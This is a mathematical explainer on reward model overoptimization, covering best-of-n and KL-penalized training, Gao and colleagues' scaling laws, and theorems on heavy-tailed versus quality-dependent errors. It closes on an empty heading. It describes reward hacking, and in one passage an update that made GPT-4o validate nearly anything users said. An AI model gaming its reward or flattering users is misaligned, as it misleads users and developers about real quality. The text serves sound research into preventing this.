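# Reward model overoptimization: telling quality-dependent errors from independent heavy-tailed errors

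## Reward models, overoptimization and the two explanations

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how good a person would judge the response to be. Developers use reward models because training a language model requires many such judgments, and collecting them from people is slow and expensive. But when developers optimize strongly for high scores, the scores can keep rising while the quality of the responses levels off or declines. Researchers call this overoptimization and treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

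The cause of the decline is less settled. One explanation is that a reward model's errors depend on the true quality of the response. Another is that the errors are independent of quality but occasionally enormous, and a hard enough search finds these rare cases. The two explanations call for different remedies, and stating either precisely requires some mathematical setup.

### Training a reward model from comparisons

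Most reward models learn from comparisons, not grades. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed people a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which was better; they released 64,832 such comparisons. The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, write as

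P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the score. A lead of 1 point means that people prefer the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 points about 95%. To fit the scores, Stiennon and colleagues took a language model that could already write summaries, added a layer that outputs a single number, and adjusted the weights to minimize the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). This loss is large when the model scores the rejected response far above the preferred one. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it.

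### Optimizing against the scores

The base policy is the language model that developers start from. ("Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output.) The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which leaves the base policy unchanged. A developer samples n responses, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. With n = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of the base policy's scores about 47% of the time. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that a flaw confined to that top percentile can therefore determine what users get while barely changing any average over all responses.

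Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights instead, step by step, so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving far from the base policy. The penalty uses the KL divergence, KL(π‖π₀), which is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses y drawn from the new policy π, with π₀ as the base policy. It is zero when the two policies agree, and its unit is the nat. Writing U for the score, the objective is to maximize

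E[U] − β·KL(π‖π₀),

where β sets the price of each nat. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps outputs near those in the reward model's training data.

This objective has an exact optimum, the tilted policy:

π_β(y) = π₀(y)·exp(U(y)/β)/Z.

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In terms of π_β, the objective is β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π_β). Since a KL divergence is never negative, the objective is largest when π = π_β. A smaller β makes the tilt stronger. If one response scores 2 points above another, the tilt raises its relative probability by a factor of about 7 at β = 1 and about 485 million at β = 0.1. Real training runs only approximate the tilted policy.

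Best-of-n has no explicit penalty, but its KL divergence from the base policy depends only on n and is given by the standard formula log n − (n − 1)/n. The divergence is about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000.

### The finding to be explained

Early evidence of overoptimization came from experiments with human judges. When Stiennon and colleagues kept optimizing against one reward model, its scores eventually became anti-correlated with people's preferences. Overoptimization has also affected a commercial product. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert recounts how OpenAI shipped an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 that made the model validate nearly anything users told it, then rolled the update back three days later. A reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had outweighed the main rewards. Lambert also distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting. An overfitted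 model does worse on fresh examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized one earns more reward even on fresh prompts, but that reward no longer matches what users want.

Tracing the whole rise and fall with human raters would cost too much, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model. In each pair of responses, the one with the higher gold score counted as preferred. They generated 100,000 of these synthetic comparisons, held out a tenth for validation, and trained proxy reward models ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. The reinforcement learning used no KL penalty, except in one set of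 runs that varied it.

Gold reward rose, peaked and fell while proxy reward kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence and a and b for fitted coefficients, the gold curves were

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d).

The coefficient a captures the early gain and b the later loss, and b shrank smoothly as the proxies grew. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 before they ran the experiment out to n = 60,000, and it predicted the new results well. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable near the start, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to go through the same rise and fall (Lambert puts it at roughly ten times), although the two methods look much more alike when plotted against proxy reward.

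One sample prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 the winning answer was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 the winner was an answer about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. By n = 30,000 the winner was an answer about potholes, and the gold score was back up to 0.55. The smooth decline appears in averages over many prompts, and a single prompt need not follow it.

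Gao and colleagues set the base policy's average gold reward to zero, so a fall below the starting level would mean a negative average. They describe a rise followed by a decline, but never state that the average went below zero. Their fitted formulas do go below zero if extended far enough. The best-of-n curve crosses zero at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and the reinforcement learning curve at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues also describe the loss as unbounded in the limit. These are extrapolations, however, and what needs explaining is why gold reward starts to decline after rising.

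The result comes from GPT-3-era models and leaves out any gap between the comparison labels and what people actually want. In *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, a forum summary of the work, leogao thinks most of the difficulty of specifying a good objective plausibly lies in this gap. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the basic shape of the result with open models, though its best-of-n runs added 25% label noise because the effect was otherwise hard to see. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) has since refitted the law to include the amount of comparison data.

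### Splitting the score into quality and error

Let V be the true reward, meaning the quality that the designers care about, and U the proxy reward that the reward model gives. In Gao and colleagues' experiment V is the gold score. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write

U = V + X,

where X is the error. Because X is simply whatever is left over, the equation cannot be wrong. All the content lies in what one assumes about X, and two properties matter: how often it takes extreme values, and whether its distribution changes with V.

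A distribution is heavy-tailed if P(X > x) shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, meaning that e^(tx)·P(X > x) goes to infinity for every t > 0. It is light-tailed if P(X > x) shrinks at least exponentially. The Gaussian is light-tailed, and a value above 10 standard deviations is about 4 × 10¹⁶ times rarer than one above 5. A Pareto distribution with P(X > x) = 1/x³ is heavy-tailed, and a value above 10 is only 8 times rarer than one above 5. The same factor of 8 applies between 500 and 1,000. A language model with a length limit can produce only finitely many responses, so its errors are bounded and, strictly speaking, not heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues count errors as heavy-tailed for practical purposes if they get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well over the range they cover.

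If the error X has the same distribution at every level of quality V, it is independent of V. Otherwise it is quality-dependent, and its mean, spread or tail can vary with V.

The easiest kind of dependence to picture is one where the average error changes with quality. A reward model that overrates fluent nonsense, for example, has a higher average error on bad responses than on good ones. Not all dependence of this kind is harmful. Doubling every proxy score doesn't change any ranking, but the error becomes 2U − V = V + 2X, whose average rises with V even if X was independent of V. Any statement about X therefore assumes that U and V are on a common scale.

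The effect of spread is less obvious. If the average error is zero at every quality level but the scores of bad responses vary more widely, the very highest scores still come mostly from bad responses. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a Gaussian example in which correct answers have a higher average score, wrong answers have a wider spread, and increasing n in best-of-n sampling first improves accuracy and then degrades it.

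Errors on good and bad responses can have the same mean and variance but different tails. For example, errors on good responses could be Gaussian while errors on bad responses follow a heavy-tailed Student-t distribution rescaled to the same variance. Comparing means and variances would not reveal the problem, but best-of-n selection would still pick bad responses once n is large enough.

None of this has to show up in the linear correlation between X and V. If the average error is zero at every level of V, the covariance is zero, however much the spread of the error varies with V. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, V is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. X is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and exactly 0 otherwise. The correlation is zero, but a response with a proxy score of 10 almost certainly has V between −1 and 1 and a large error, since the only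 other possibility is V = 10. Kwa and colleagues say that average true reward approaches 0 as the score threshold rises. The densities give a limit of 1 instead, because responses with V near 1 need slightly less error to reach the threshold, and far out in a Gaussian tail a slightly smaller error is much more likely. Their point still holds, because if X were normal with mean 0 and variance 4 at every level of V, expected true reward at score u would be u/5, which grows without limit instead of levelling off.

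Many writers call quality-dependent error "correlated error". The term is awkward given this example, and "correlated" has two other uses in the same literature. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) uses it for errors that several evaluators share. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) uses it for a correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward, which a reward model can have even when its error is independent of quality.

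### Two explanations for the fall

Gao and colleagues saw that their curves rule out the simplest account. If V and X are independent and both normal, then

E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[U])·Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)).

That is an upward-sloping straight line, so more proxy reward always means more true reward on average, even though part of the selection effort is wasted on noise. Gold reward fell, so either the noise has a different kind of distribution or something besides independent noise contributed.

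In the quality-dependent explanation, the error distribution changes with true reward so that worse responses fill the top of the score range. This can happen even when the errors are Gaussian. Gao and colleagues leaned toward this explanation, suggesting that optimization pushes responses outside the range of the training data, where features that used to track quality stop doing so. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps. Kwa and colleagues also attribute the 2022 result to dependence between error and true reward, and suggest that policies optimized for high error may activate features of the proxy that are undesirable by the true standard.

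The heavy-tail explanation doesn't require errors to depend on quality. At moderate scores, a higher U is evidence of a higher V, so selection helps at first. But with the Pareto errors above, the largest error is around 10 among a thousand responses and around 100 among a million, while the best true reward among a million standard normal draws is only about 5. With enough responses, the selected response is just the one with the largest error. Since that error is independent of quality, the selected response's expected true reward drifts back to the base policy's average. Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic Goodhart" for the extreme case, in which proxy reward grows without limit while true reward ends no higher than under the base policy. They also acknowledge that OpenAI's 2022 reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors even if the open models they tested did not, which would directly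 explain Gao and colleagues' curves.

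## Independent errors: how the tail decides what selection finds

When a reward model's error is independent of true reward, the tail of the error distribution determines how much evidence of quality a very high score provides, from almost none to near-proof.

### An example with two quality levels

Let V be 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, each with probability 1/2, and let the error have density p in both cases. A response with score s has an error of s − 1 if it is correct and an error of s if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it is correct are

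P(V = 1 | U = s) / P(V = 0 | U = s) = p(s − 1)/p(s).

So the probability that V = 1 depends only on how much rarer an error of s is than an error of s − 1. The table gives this probability for three error distributions.

| Score s | Gaussian (standard deviation 1) | Laplace (scale 1) | Student-t (3 degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.818 | 0.731 | 0.754 |
| 5 | 0.989 | 0.731 | 0.685 |
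| 20 | above 0.999999 | 0.731 | 0.551 |

For the Gaussian, the odds are e^(s − 1/2), which grow without limit. The Laplace density is ½e^(−|x|), so each extra unit of error is e times rarer, and the odds stay at e for every score above 1. For the Student-t distribution, the odds are ((3 + s²)/(3 + (s − 1)²))². They peak near s = 2.3, where the probability is about 0.76, and then fall back towards 1. An error of 20 is nearly as common as an error of 19, so a score of 20 is weak evidence about which of the two occurred.

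The larger variance of the Student-t errors here, 3 instead of 1, doesn't cause the decline. With Gaussian errors of variance 3, the probability rises from 0.82 at s = 5 to 0.998 at s = 20. A wider Gaussian only raises the score needed to reach a given probability.

### Why one large error beats a compromise

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, first made the argument that Kwa and colleagues later published. It advised optimizing as hard as you like if the error is light-tailed, but holding back if it is heavy-tailed. The reasoning concerns the most probable way for quality and error to add up to a high total.

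Suppose quality V is standard normal and the score V + X is 10. If the error X is also standard normal, V = 5, X = 5 has a density e^25 (about 70 billion) times that of V = 0, X = 10. Each additional unit reduces a Gaussian variable's density by a larger factor than the last, so a high score is most likely to be split between quality and error. Selecting for a high score therefore also selects for quality.

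Now suppose the error has a density proportional to 1/x⁴ for large x. Raising the error from 5 to 10 divides its density by only 16, while raising V from 0 to 5 still divides its density by about 270,000. An error of 10 with ordinary quality (V = 0) is now about 17,000 times more probable than an even split of 5 and 5. The gap widens as the score rises, because each further unit of error reduces the density by a smaller factor, while each further unit of quality reduces it by a larger one.

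### Two theorems about high thresholds

Kwa and colleagues formalize this in two theorems. They keep only responses with U ≥ t and ask what happens to the average true reward as t grows. This is close to best-of-n, whose winner typically comes from about the top 1/n of scores. They prove separate results for training with a KL penalty.

Theorem 6 covers very light-tailed errors, such as Gaussian errors, for which P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows. If V is independent of X and has a finite mean and no upper bound, then E[V | U ≥ t] goes to infinity. To see why, let c be any quality level. A response with V below c needs an error above t − c to pass the threshold, while a response with V above c + 1 can pass with an error one unit smaller. As t grows, the larger error becomes vanishingly rare relative to the smaller one, so among responses that pass, the ratio of those with V above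 c + 1 to those with V below c grows without limit. The average V of passing responses therefore eventually exceeds c. Since this holds for every c, the average goes to infinity.

Theorem 5 gives conditions for the opposite outcome, in which E[V | U ≥ t] returns to E[V]. V and X must again be independent, and V must have a finite mean. The error must also be subexponential, which means that for two independent errors, P(X₁ + X₂ > x)/P(X > x) tends to 2. A huge sum of two errors is then nearly always due to one huge error. Pareto, log-normal and Student-t errors are all subexponential. The tail of V must also be lighter than the tail of X by more than a linear factor, meaning that t^p·P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero for some p > 1.

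To see why this works, note that selection multiplies the probability of each quality level v by

Q(v) = P(X > t − v)/P(X > t),

up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. If Q is close to 1 wherever V is likely to be, selection has hardly changed the distribution of quality. Kwa and colleagues choose a slowly growing function h(t) and check four regions:

- **V below −h(t).** Such low quality was already rare, and selection makes it rarer.
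- **V between −h(t) and h(t).** This region ends up with nearly all the probability. The error's tail is so flat here that Q stays near 1. If P(X > x) = 1/x³, the threshold is 1,000,000 and h(t) is 1,000, then Q differs from 1 by at most about 0.3%.
- **V between h(t) and t − h(t).** Quality and error are both sizeable, which is the compromise that a heavy-tailed error makes improbable. Its probability shrinks faster than P(X > t)/t, fast enough to cancel the fact that V itself may be nearly as large as t.
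- **V above t − h(t).** Quality reaches the threshold almost unaided. The condition on the two tails makes this too rare to affect the average.

Only the second region matters in the limit, and selection leaves it alone.

Theorem 5 also describes the worst case under independent error. For any fixed error x, the score reaches the threshold t exactly when V ≥ t − x, and conditioning on this can't lower the expected value of V. Averaging over x, the selected responses are therefore at least as good on average as the base policy's. This isn't guaranteed when the error depends on quality.

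Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n for n up to 65,536, with 100 trials for each n. In most runs, the standard deviation of true reward was twice that of the error, so the proxy's correlation with true reward was about 0.89. With normal errors, the selected sample's true reward kept rising as n grew. With Student-t and log-normal errors, it rose and then fell. The fall began at an n of around 100 or 1,000 in five of the six cases. In the sixth, where the errors had 5 degrees of freedom and true reward had 10, the peak came only near the top of the range. With Lévy errors, whose tail is so heavy that the mean is infinite, selection never raised true reward significantly above its starting level.

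### Three outcomes when true reward is bounded

Many measures of true reward have a maximum. A correctness check, for example, returns only 0 or 1. Theorem 6 doesn't apply then, and neither theorem covers Laplace errors, for which P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) settles at a constant. Gui and colleagues handle all of these cases with one quantity, the rate at which the log of the error density falls:

ψ(t) = −(d/dt) log p(t).

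In the two-level example, the log odds that a response is correct are the integral of ψ from s − 1 to s. A correct response has one more unit of quality, so it needs one unit less of error to reach the same score, and ψ measures how much more probable that makes the score.

Suppose ψ(t) tends to a limit λ as t grows. Then for any bounded V that is independent of the error, expected true reward at an extreme score tends to

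m(λ) = E[V·e^(λV)]/E[e^(λV)],

where both averages are over the base policy. Gui and colleagues call this result the hazard trichotomy, because it has three cases:

- If λ is infinite, as with Gaussian errors, expected true reward rises to its maximum.
- If λ is positive and finite, it levels off between the base average and the maximum. Laplace errors with scale b have λ = 1/b.
- If λ is zero, as with Student-t, Pareto and log-normal errors, it returns to the base average.

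With V equal to 0 or 1 and λ = 1, m(λ) is e/(1 + e), the 0.731 in the table. In the middle case, reweighting responses by e^(V/b) is exactly what the tilted policy would do if a developer could optimize the true reward with β = b. Laplace errors therefore limit selection to the gain possible with a perfect reward model and a KL penalty of weight b.

The limit doesn't determine whether expected true reward rises steadily with the score. Gui and colleagues prove that expected true reward never falls as the score rises, for every distribution of V, if and only if ψ never decreases, which means the error density is log-concave. Gaussian and Laplace errors meet this condition. If ψ decreases anywhere, then for some pair of quality levels, expected quality falls over part of the range as the score rises. For Student-t errors with 3 degrees of freedom, ψ(t) is 4t/(3 + t²), which rises until t =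 √3 and then falls towards zero. This is why the last column of the table starts above the Laplace column and ends below it.

### When true reward is heavy-tailed too

Theorem 5 requires the tail of the true reward V to be much lighter than the tail of the error X. If both tails are heavy, a huge score still usually has a single cause, but that cause may be high true reward. For example, if P(V > x) = 1/x² and P(X > x) = 1/x³, then at a threshold of 100 a large V is about 100 times more likely than a large X, and selection works very well. If the two tails are identical, either cause is equally likely, and expected true reward still grows in proportion to the threshold.

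An error tail that is only slightly heavier than the quality tail shows why Theorem 5 requires more than a linear factor between them. With the two tails swapped, P(V > x) = 1/x³ and P(X > x) = 1/x² for x above 1, and the base average of V is 1.5. Among responses that pass a high threshold t, only about one in t gets there through quality, but those responses have an average V of about 1.5t. They add about 1.5 to the overall average however large t is, so expected true reward settles at 3 instead of returning to 1.5. If P(V > x) is 1/x⁴ instead, the share of excellent responses shrinks faster than their average V grows, and expected true reward returns to its base average.

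El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, find the same dividing line with a different method. They keep the top fraction α of responses by score and track the correlation between score and true reward within that group as α shrinks. For two independent power laws, the correlation tends to 1 if true reward has the thicker tail and becomes negative if the error does.

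### Weak and strong versions of Goodhart's law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang use this correlation to define two versions of Goodhart's law. The correlation falls to zero in the weak version, so pushing the score higher is useless, and turns negative in the strong version, so pushing it higher is harmful.

Suppose the error is independent of true reward, which is uniform between 0 and 1. If the error is exponential, then above some threshold of proxy reward, the correlation between proxy and true reward is zero and expected true reward stays constant. If the error follows a power law instead, expected true reward rises, then drops sharply and returns to the base average, and the correlation turns negative along the way.

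The sign is negative, even though the errors are independent of quality, because power-law errors overshoot a higher threshold by more on average. If P(X > x) = 1/x³, errors above x average 1.5x. With a score threshold of 10, a response with V = 0 needs an error of at least 10 to pass, and those that pass have an average score of 15. A response with V = 1 needs an error of only 9, and those that pass have an average score of 1 + 13.5 = 14.5, so the worse responses that pass score higher on average.

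Correlation is a less reliable guide to true reward when tails are light. When V and X are both Gaussian, the correlation among top responses also falls to zero, though extremely slowly, while expected true reward keeps rising without limit. The correlation falls because the selected scores bunch up just above the threshold, leaving little variation in score. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, call this case "benign" and redefine "weak" to mean that expected true reward stays below its maximum and "strong" to mean that it goes to its minimum. A return to the base average under power-law errors is therefore "strong" by the 2024 definition and "weak" by the 2025 one.

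El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a rule of thumb that selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the overall correlation between score and true reward. For ρ = 0.99, the threshold is the top 14%, which would rule out almost any use of best-of-n. The rule is very rough. It depends on thick-tailed errors, and in their own calculation with two power laws, selection became counterproductive only at around the top one in 4 million, whereas the rule gives about one in 256.

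They could not solve the log-normal case. In their numerical results, expected true reward rose, fell and then rose again to a new high, but they warned that the computation might be unreliable. Log-normal errors have λ = 0, so by the hazard trichotomy expected true reward must eventually return to the base average, even if the second rise is real.

### How quickly the benefit disappears

These results all describe limits, but real searches use a finite number of samples. For Student-t errors with ν degrees of freedom, Gui and colleagues show that the advantage of best-of-n over a random response eventually shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/ν). This happens because the largest of n errors grows like n^(1/ν), and so does the winning score. At a large score s, ψ is about (ν + 1)/s, which raises expected true reward by only about Var(V)·(ν + 1)/s.

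In the two-level example with ν = 3, accuracy peaks at n = 11, where the winner is correct about 73% of the time. It then drops to about 66% at n = 100, 58% at n = 1,000 and 54% at n = 10,000. Halving the remaining advantage over 50% takes about 8 times as many samples. With ν = 10 it takes about 1,000 times as many, and with ν = 30 about a billion times as many.

The peak also moves to larger sample sizes as ν, the degrees of freedom, increases. Gui and colleagues estimate its position as 1/P(T > √ν), where T is a Student-t variable with ν degrees of freedom. This gives 4, 11 and 26 for ν = 1, 3 and 5, close to the exact values of 5, 11 and 22–24, and about 200 for ν = 10 and 330,000 for ν = 30. Scaling the errors up or down hardly moves the peak and mainly changes its height. A developer whose errors have 10 degrees of freedom and who never samples more than 100 responses would see only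 improvement, even though the errors are heavy-tailed by definition. Gui and colleagues' simulations show the same pattern.

Rare faults can go unnoticed in the same way. If a fraction η of responses, chosen independently of quality, get heavy-tailed errors and the rest get Gaussian ones, average quality under best-of-n still always returns to the base average as n grows. But Gui and colleagues prove that the faults can change the accuracy of best-of-n by at most n·η. With one faulty score in a million, that is at most a tenth of a percentage point at n = 1,000. A curve measured up to some n therefore can't rule out a decline at larger n.

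A decline also doesn't prove that the errors are heavy-tailed in the strict sense. In the two-level example, let 99% of errors be Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and the other 1% be Gaussian with standard deviation 10. This mixture is light-tailed, so the probability that a response is correct approaches 1 as the score increases. But that probability is 0.93 at a score of 3.5 and only 0.51 at a score of 6, where nearly every response has an error from the wide component. It doesn't return to 0.9 until the score is about 220, which is 22 standard deviations out even for the wide component and too high for any realistic search to reach.

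## Independent errors under a KL penalty

The KL penalty discourages a policy from moving far from the base policy, but Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores are heavy-tailed, some policies stay extremely close to it and still earn an enormous average score. Training may not end up at one of these policies, and the exact optimum of the penalized objective behaves much better.

### A large gain for almost no KL

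Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues applies to any heavy-tailed distribution Q with a finite mean. However high a target M and however small a budget ε, some distribution P has a mean above M and KL(P‖Q) below ε. The proof builds P directly:

1. Choose a constant c and a threshold t larger than c.
2. Scale up the part of Q above t evenly, so that its total probability is c/t, and scale down the rest to 1 − c/t.
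3. This moves a probability of nearly c/t from ordinary values to values above t, so for large t the mean rises by at least about c.
4. The ratio of P to Q takes only two values, one on each side of t, so the cost is

KL(P‖Q) = (c/t)·log[(c/t)/Q(X > t)] + (1 − c/t)·log[(1 − c/t)/Q(X ≤ t)].

The second term goes to zero as t grows. The first is at most (c/t)·(−log Q(X > t)). For a heavy-tailed Q and any a > 0, Q(X > t) eventually exceeds e^(−at), so the first term falls below ac. Since a can be as small as we like, the KL penalty goes to zero while the gain stays at c or more.

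Take a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and c = 1. At t = 100, the construction raises the probability of exceeding t from about 1.1 in a million to 1 in 100, at a cost of 0.08 nats. At t = 1,000 it raises a probability of about 1.1 in a billion to 1 in 1,000, for 0.013 nats. The mean gain is about 1.5 both times, because values above t average about 1.5t. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 1, which is the proof's lower bound.)

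The same construction is expensive for light tails. This table gives its cost in nats with c = 1:

| Threshold t | Student-t (3 degrees of freedom) | Laplace (scale 1) | Gaussian (standard deviation 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.95 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.99 | 500 |

The mean gain is close to 1 throughout for the Laplace and Gaussian distributions. The KL divergence for the Laplace distribution settles at 1 nat, so exponential tails are the boundary case.

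The gain in the mean can also grow while the KL divergence shrinks. If the part of the Student-t distribution above t gets probability 1/t^0.8 instead of 1/t, the mean rises by about 6 at t = 1,000, with a KL divergence of 0.056 nats, and by about 24 at t = 1,000,000, with a KL divergence of less than 0.0005 nats.

### Light tails limit the gain

Theorem 2 is the counterpart for light tails. If V is light-tailed under Q, a bound on KL(P‖Q) also bounds the mean of V under P, and the possible gain shrinks to zero with the KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues argue that the cheapest way to reach a given mean is an exponential tilt of Q. A standard inequality gives the same result. For every λ > 0,

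E_P[V] ≤ (KL(P‖Q) + log E_Q[e^(λV)])/λ.

The right-hand side is finite for some λ if the error has light tails, but infinite for every λ if the error has heavy tails, so in the heavy-tailed case the inequality gives no bound.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that the gain in mean reward is at most proportional to the square root of the KL divergence when the reward's tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. For a standard normal reward the limit is √(2·KL), so 0.013 nats can raise the mean by at most 0.16 standard deviations. In the Student-t example, the same KL divergence raised the mean by 0.87 standard deviations, and a higher threshold would have raised it more.

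### From score distributions to language models

Theorems 1 and 2 are about distributions of numbers, whereas a language model generates text one token at a time. Theorem 3 connects the two using two facts about language models: adding a token to a text has only one possible result, and the reward depends only on the finished text.

As in Theorem 1, we can multiply the base policy's probability of every complete response scoring above t by one constant, and that of every other response by another. Responses with equal scores keep their relative probabilities, so the KL divergence between the new and base response distributions equals the divergence between their score distributions. A policy that generates one token at a time can produce exactly the new distribution by choosing each token with its conditional probability under that distribution, given the text so far, because these probabilities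 multiply to give the probability of the whole response. So if the base policy's scores are heavy-tailed, a token-by-token policy can have an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

Corollary 1 covers the case where the true reward V is light-tailed but errors make the proxy reward U heavy-tailed. In this case, there are policies whose average proxy reward goes to infinity while their KL divergence goes to zero. By Theorem 2, their average true reward approaches a value no higher than the base policy's. This combination of unbounded proxy reward and no gain in true reward is called catastrophic Goodhart. In the example above, the policy with t = 1,000 would behave like the base policy in 999 of 1,000 responses, and the remaining response would have an extreme proxy reward.

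These results require V to be light-tailed, but they don't require independence. In the comments on *catastrophic goodhart in rl with kl penalty*, a LessWrong post presenting the same theorems, a reader asked what happens when true reward and error are both heavy-tailed. Kwa replied that it "could be anything", since a small KL divergence hardly restricts the mean of a heavy-tailed quantity.

### Independent error cancels out of the tilted policy

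Corollary 1 shows only that bad policies exist. They are not optimal when the tilted policy exists and the error is independent.

Let p(v) and q(x) be the densities of true reward and error under the base policy. Since they are independent, their joint density is p(v)·q(x). The tilted policy multiplies this by exp(U/β), and because U = V + X, the result is proportional to

[p(v)·e^(v/β)]·[q(x)·e^(x/β)].

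To get the distribution of true reward alone, integrate over x. The second bracket becomes a constant, which normalization removes. True reward under the tilted policy therefore has a density proportional to p(v)·e^(v/β), exactly as if the developer had optimized the true reward with the same β. Its average is

E[V·e^(V/β)]/E[e^(V/β)] = m(1/β),

where m is the function from the hazard trichotomy. There the error's tail fixed the argument of m, but here the developer sets it by choosing β.

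The derivative of m(λ) is the variance of V under the tilt; *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) gives the calculation for tilted policies in general. A variance is never negative, so average true reward can only rise as β falls, from the base average towards its maximum.

Two other papers contain this result as a special case. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) derives the extra weight that a misspecified reward puts on each quality level. In the notation used here, this weight is E[e^(X/β) | V = v], which is the same for every v if the error is independent of quality. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) compares optimizing the true reward with optimizing a proxy at the same β, and concludes that a smaller β makes errors in the proxy more damaging. Under independence, however, its formula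 for the loss of true reward gives zero at every β.

The error must be independent of quality among the base policy's responses to each prompt, because the tilt reweights responses within a prompt. An error shared by all responses to a prompt doesn't change the policy, since it cancels in the normalization.

Kwa and colleagues claim a similar result in their Theorem 4. If V and X are both light-tailed, V has no upper bound and U has a continuous distribution, then average true reward under the tilted policy goes to infinity as β goes to zero. The statement omits independence, but their discussion makes clear that the theorem needs it. The factorization gives the same limit and also shows that average true reward never decreases as β falls. It also applies when true reward is bounded, as with a correctness check. It is the safer argument, because the last step of the published proof assumes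 what it is meant to prove, that average true reward is infinite.

Theorem 4 also needs a stricter condition than light tails. Laplace errors are light-tailed, but if their scale is b, E[e^(X/β)] is infinite for every β ≤ b, so no tilted policy exists for those β. For β to approach zero, both upper tails must be lighter than every exponential.

### What independent error costs

The error X cancels out of the distribution of the true reward V but still adds to the KL divergence. When X and V are independent, the divergence is the sum of one part from shifting V and one part from shifting X. By the formulas in *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*, the error's share of each additional nat of KL divergence is Var(X)/(Var(V) + Var(X)), with both variances taken under the current tilted policy.

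Suppose the true reward V is standard normal and the error X is normal with variance 9. With a KL budget of 10 nats, optimizing a perfect reward model would raise average true reward by 4.5. Optimizing this one raises it by only 1.4, because nine tenths of the budget goes to increasing the error.

Heavy-tailed errors can waste much more KL divergence. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) shows that a tilted policy exists for every β when the set of responses is finite, as any real set is. A crude, finite example can therefore stand in for a heavy tail. Half of all responses are correct (V = 1) and half are not (V = 0). Independently of this, one response in a million has an error of 100, and the rest have no error. With a perfect reward model, β = 1 gives 73% accuracy at a KL divergence of 0.11 nats. With the flawed one, β = 1 gives the same accuracy at 13.9 nats, nearly all of which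 comes from making the one-in-a-million responses common. At β = 7.2, half the policy's responses have the huge error, and the KL divergence is 6.2 nats, but accuracy is only 53%.

On the same scores, best-of-10 is correct 99.9% of the time at a KL divergence of about 0.7 nats, while a tilted policy with that divergence is correct about 53% of the time. But best-of-n accuracy eventually falls as n grows, to 75% at n of about 1.4 million, whereas the tilted policy's accuracy never falls as β decreases. Tilting multiplies the odds of a correct response by e^(1/β) whether or not the response has a huge error. In best-of-n, a response that has the only huge error in the sample wins whether or not it is correct.

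As long as the tilted policy exists, independent heavy-tailed error can use up the KL budget and shrink the gain in true reward, but it can't push true reward below the base policy's average or make it decline as β falls. If true reward declines along a sequence of exact tilted policies, the errors must depend on quality.

Reinforcement learning may not closely follow the sequence of tilted policies. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that on a summarization task and a safety task, two widely used training algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell well short of the best proxy reward attainable at each KL divergence, while best-of-n came close. A decline during an ordinary training run is therefore weaker evidence against independence than a decline along that sequence.

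### When no tilted policy exists

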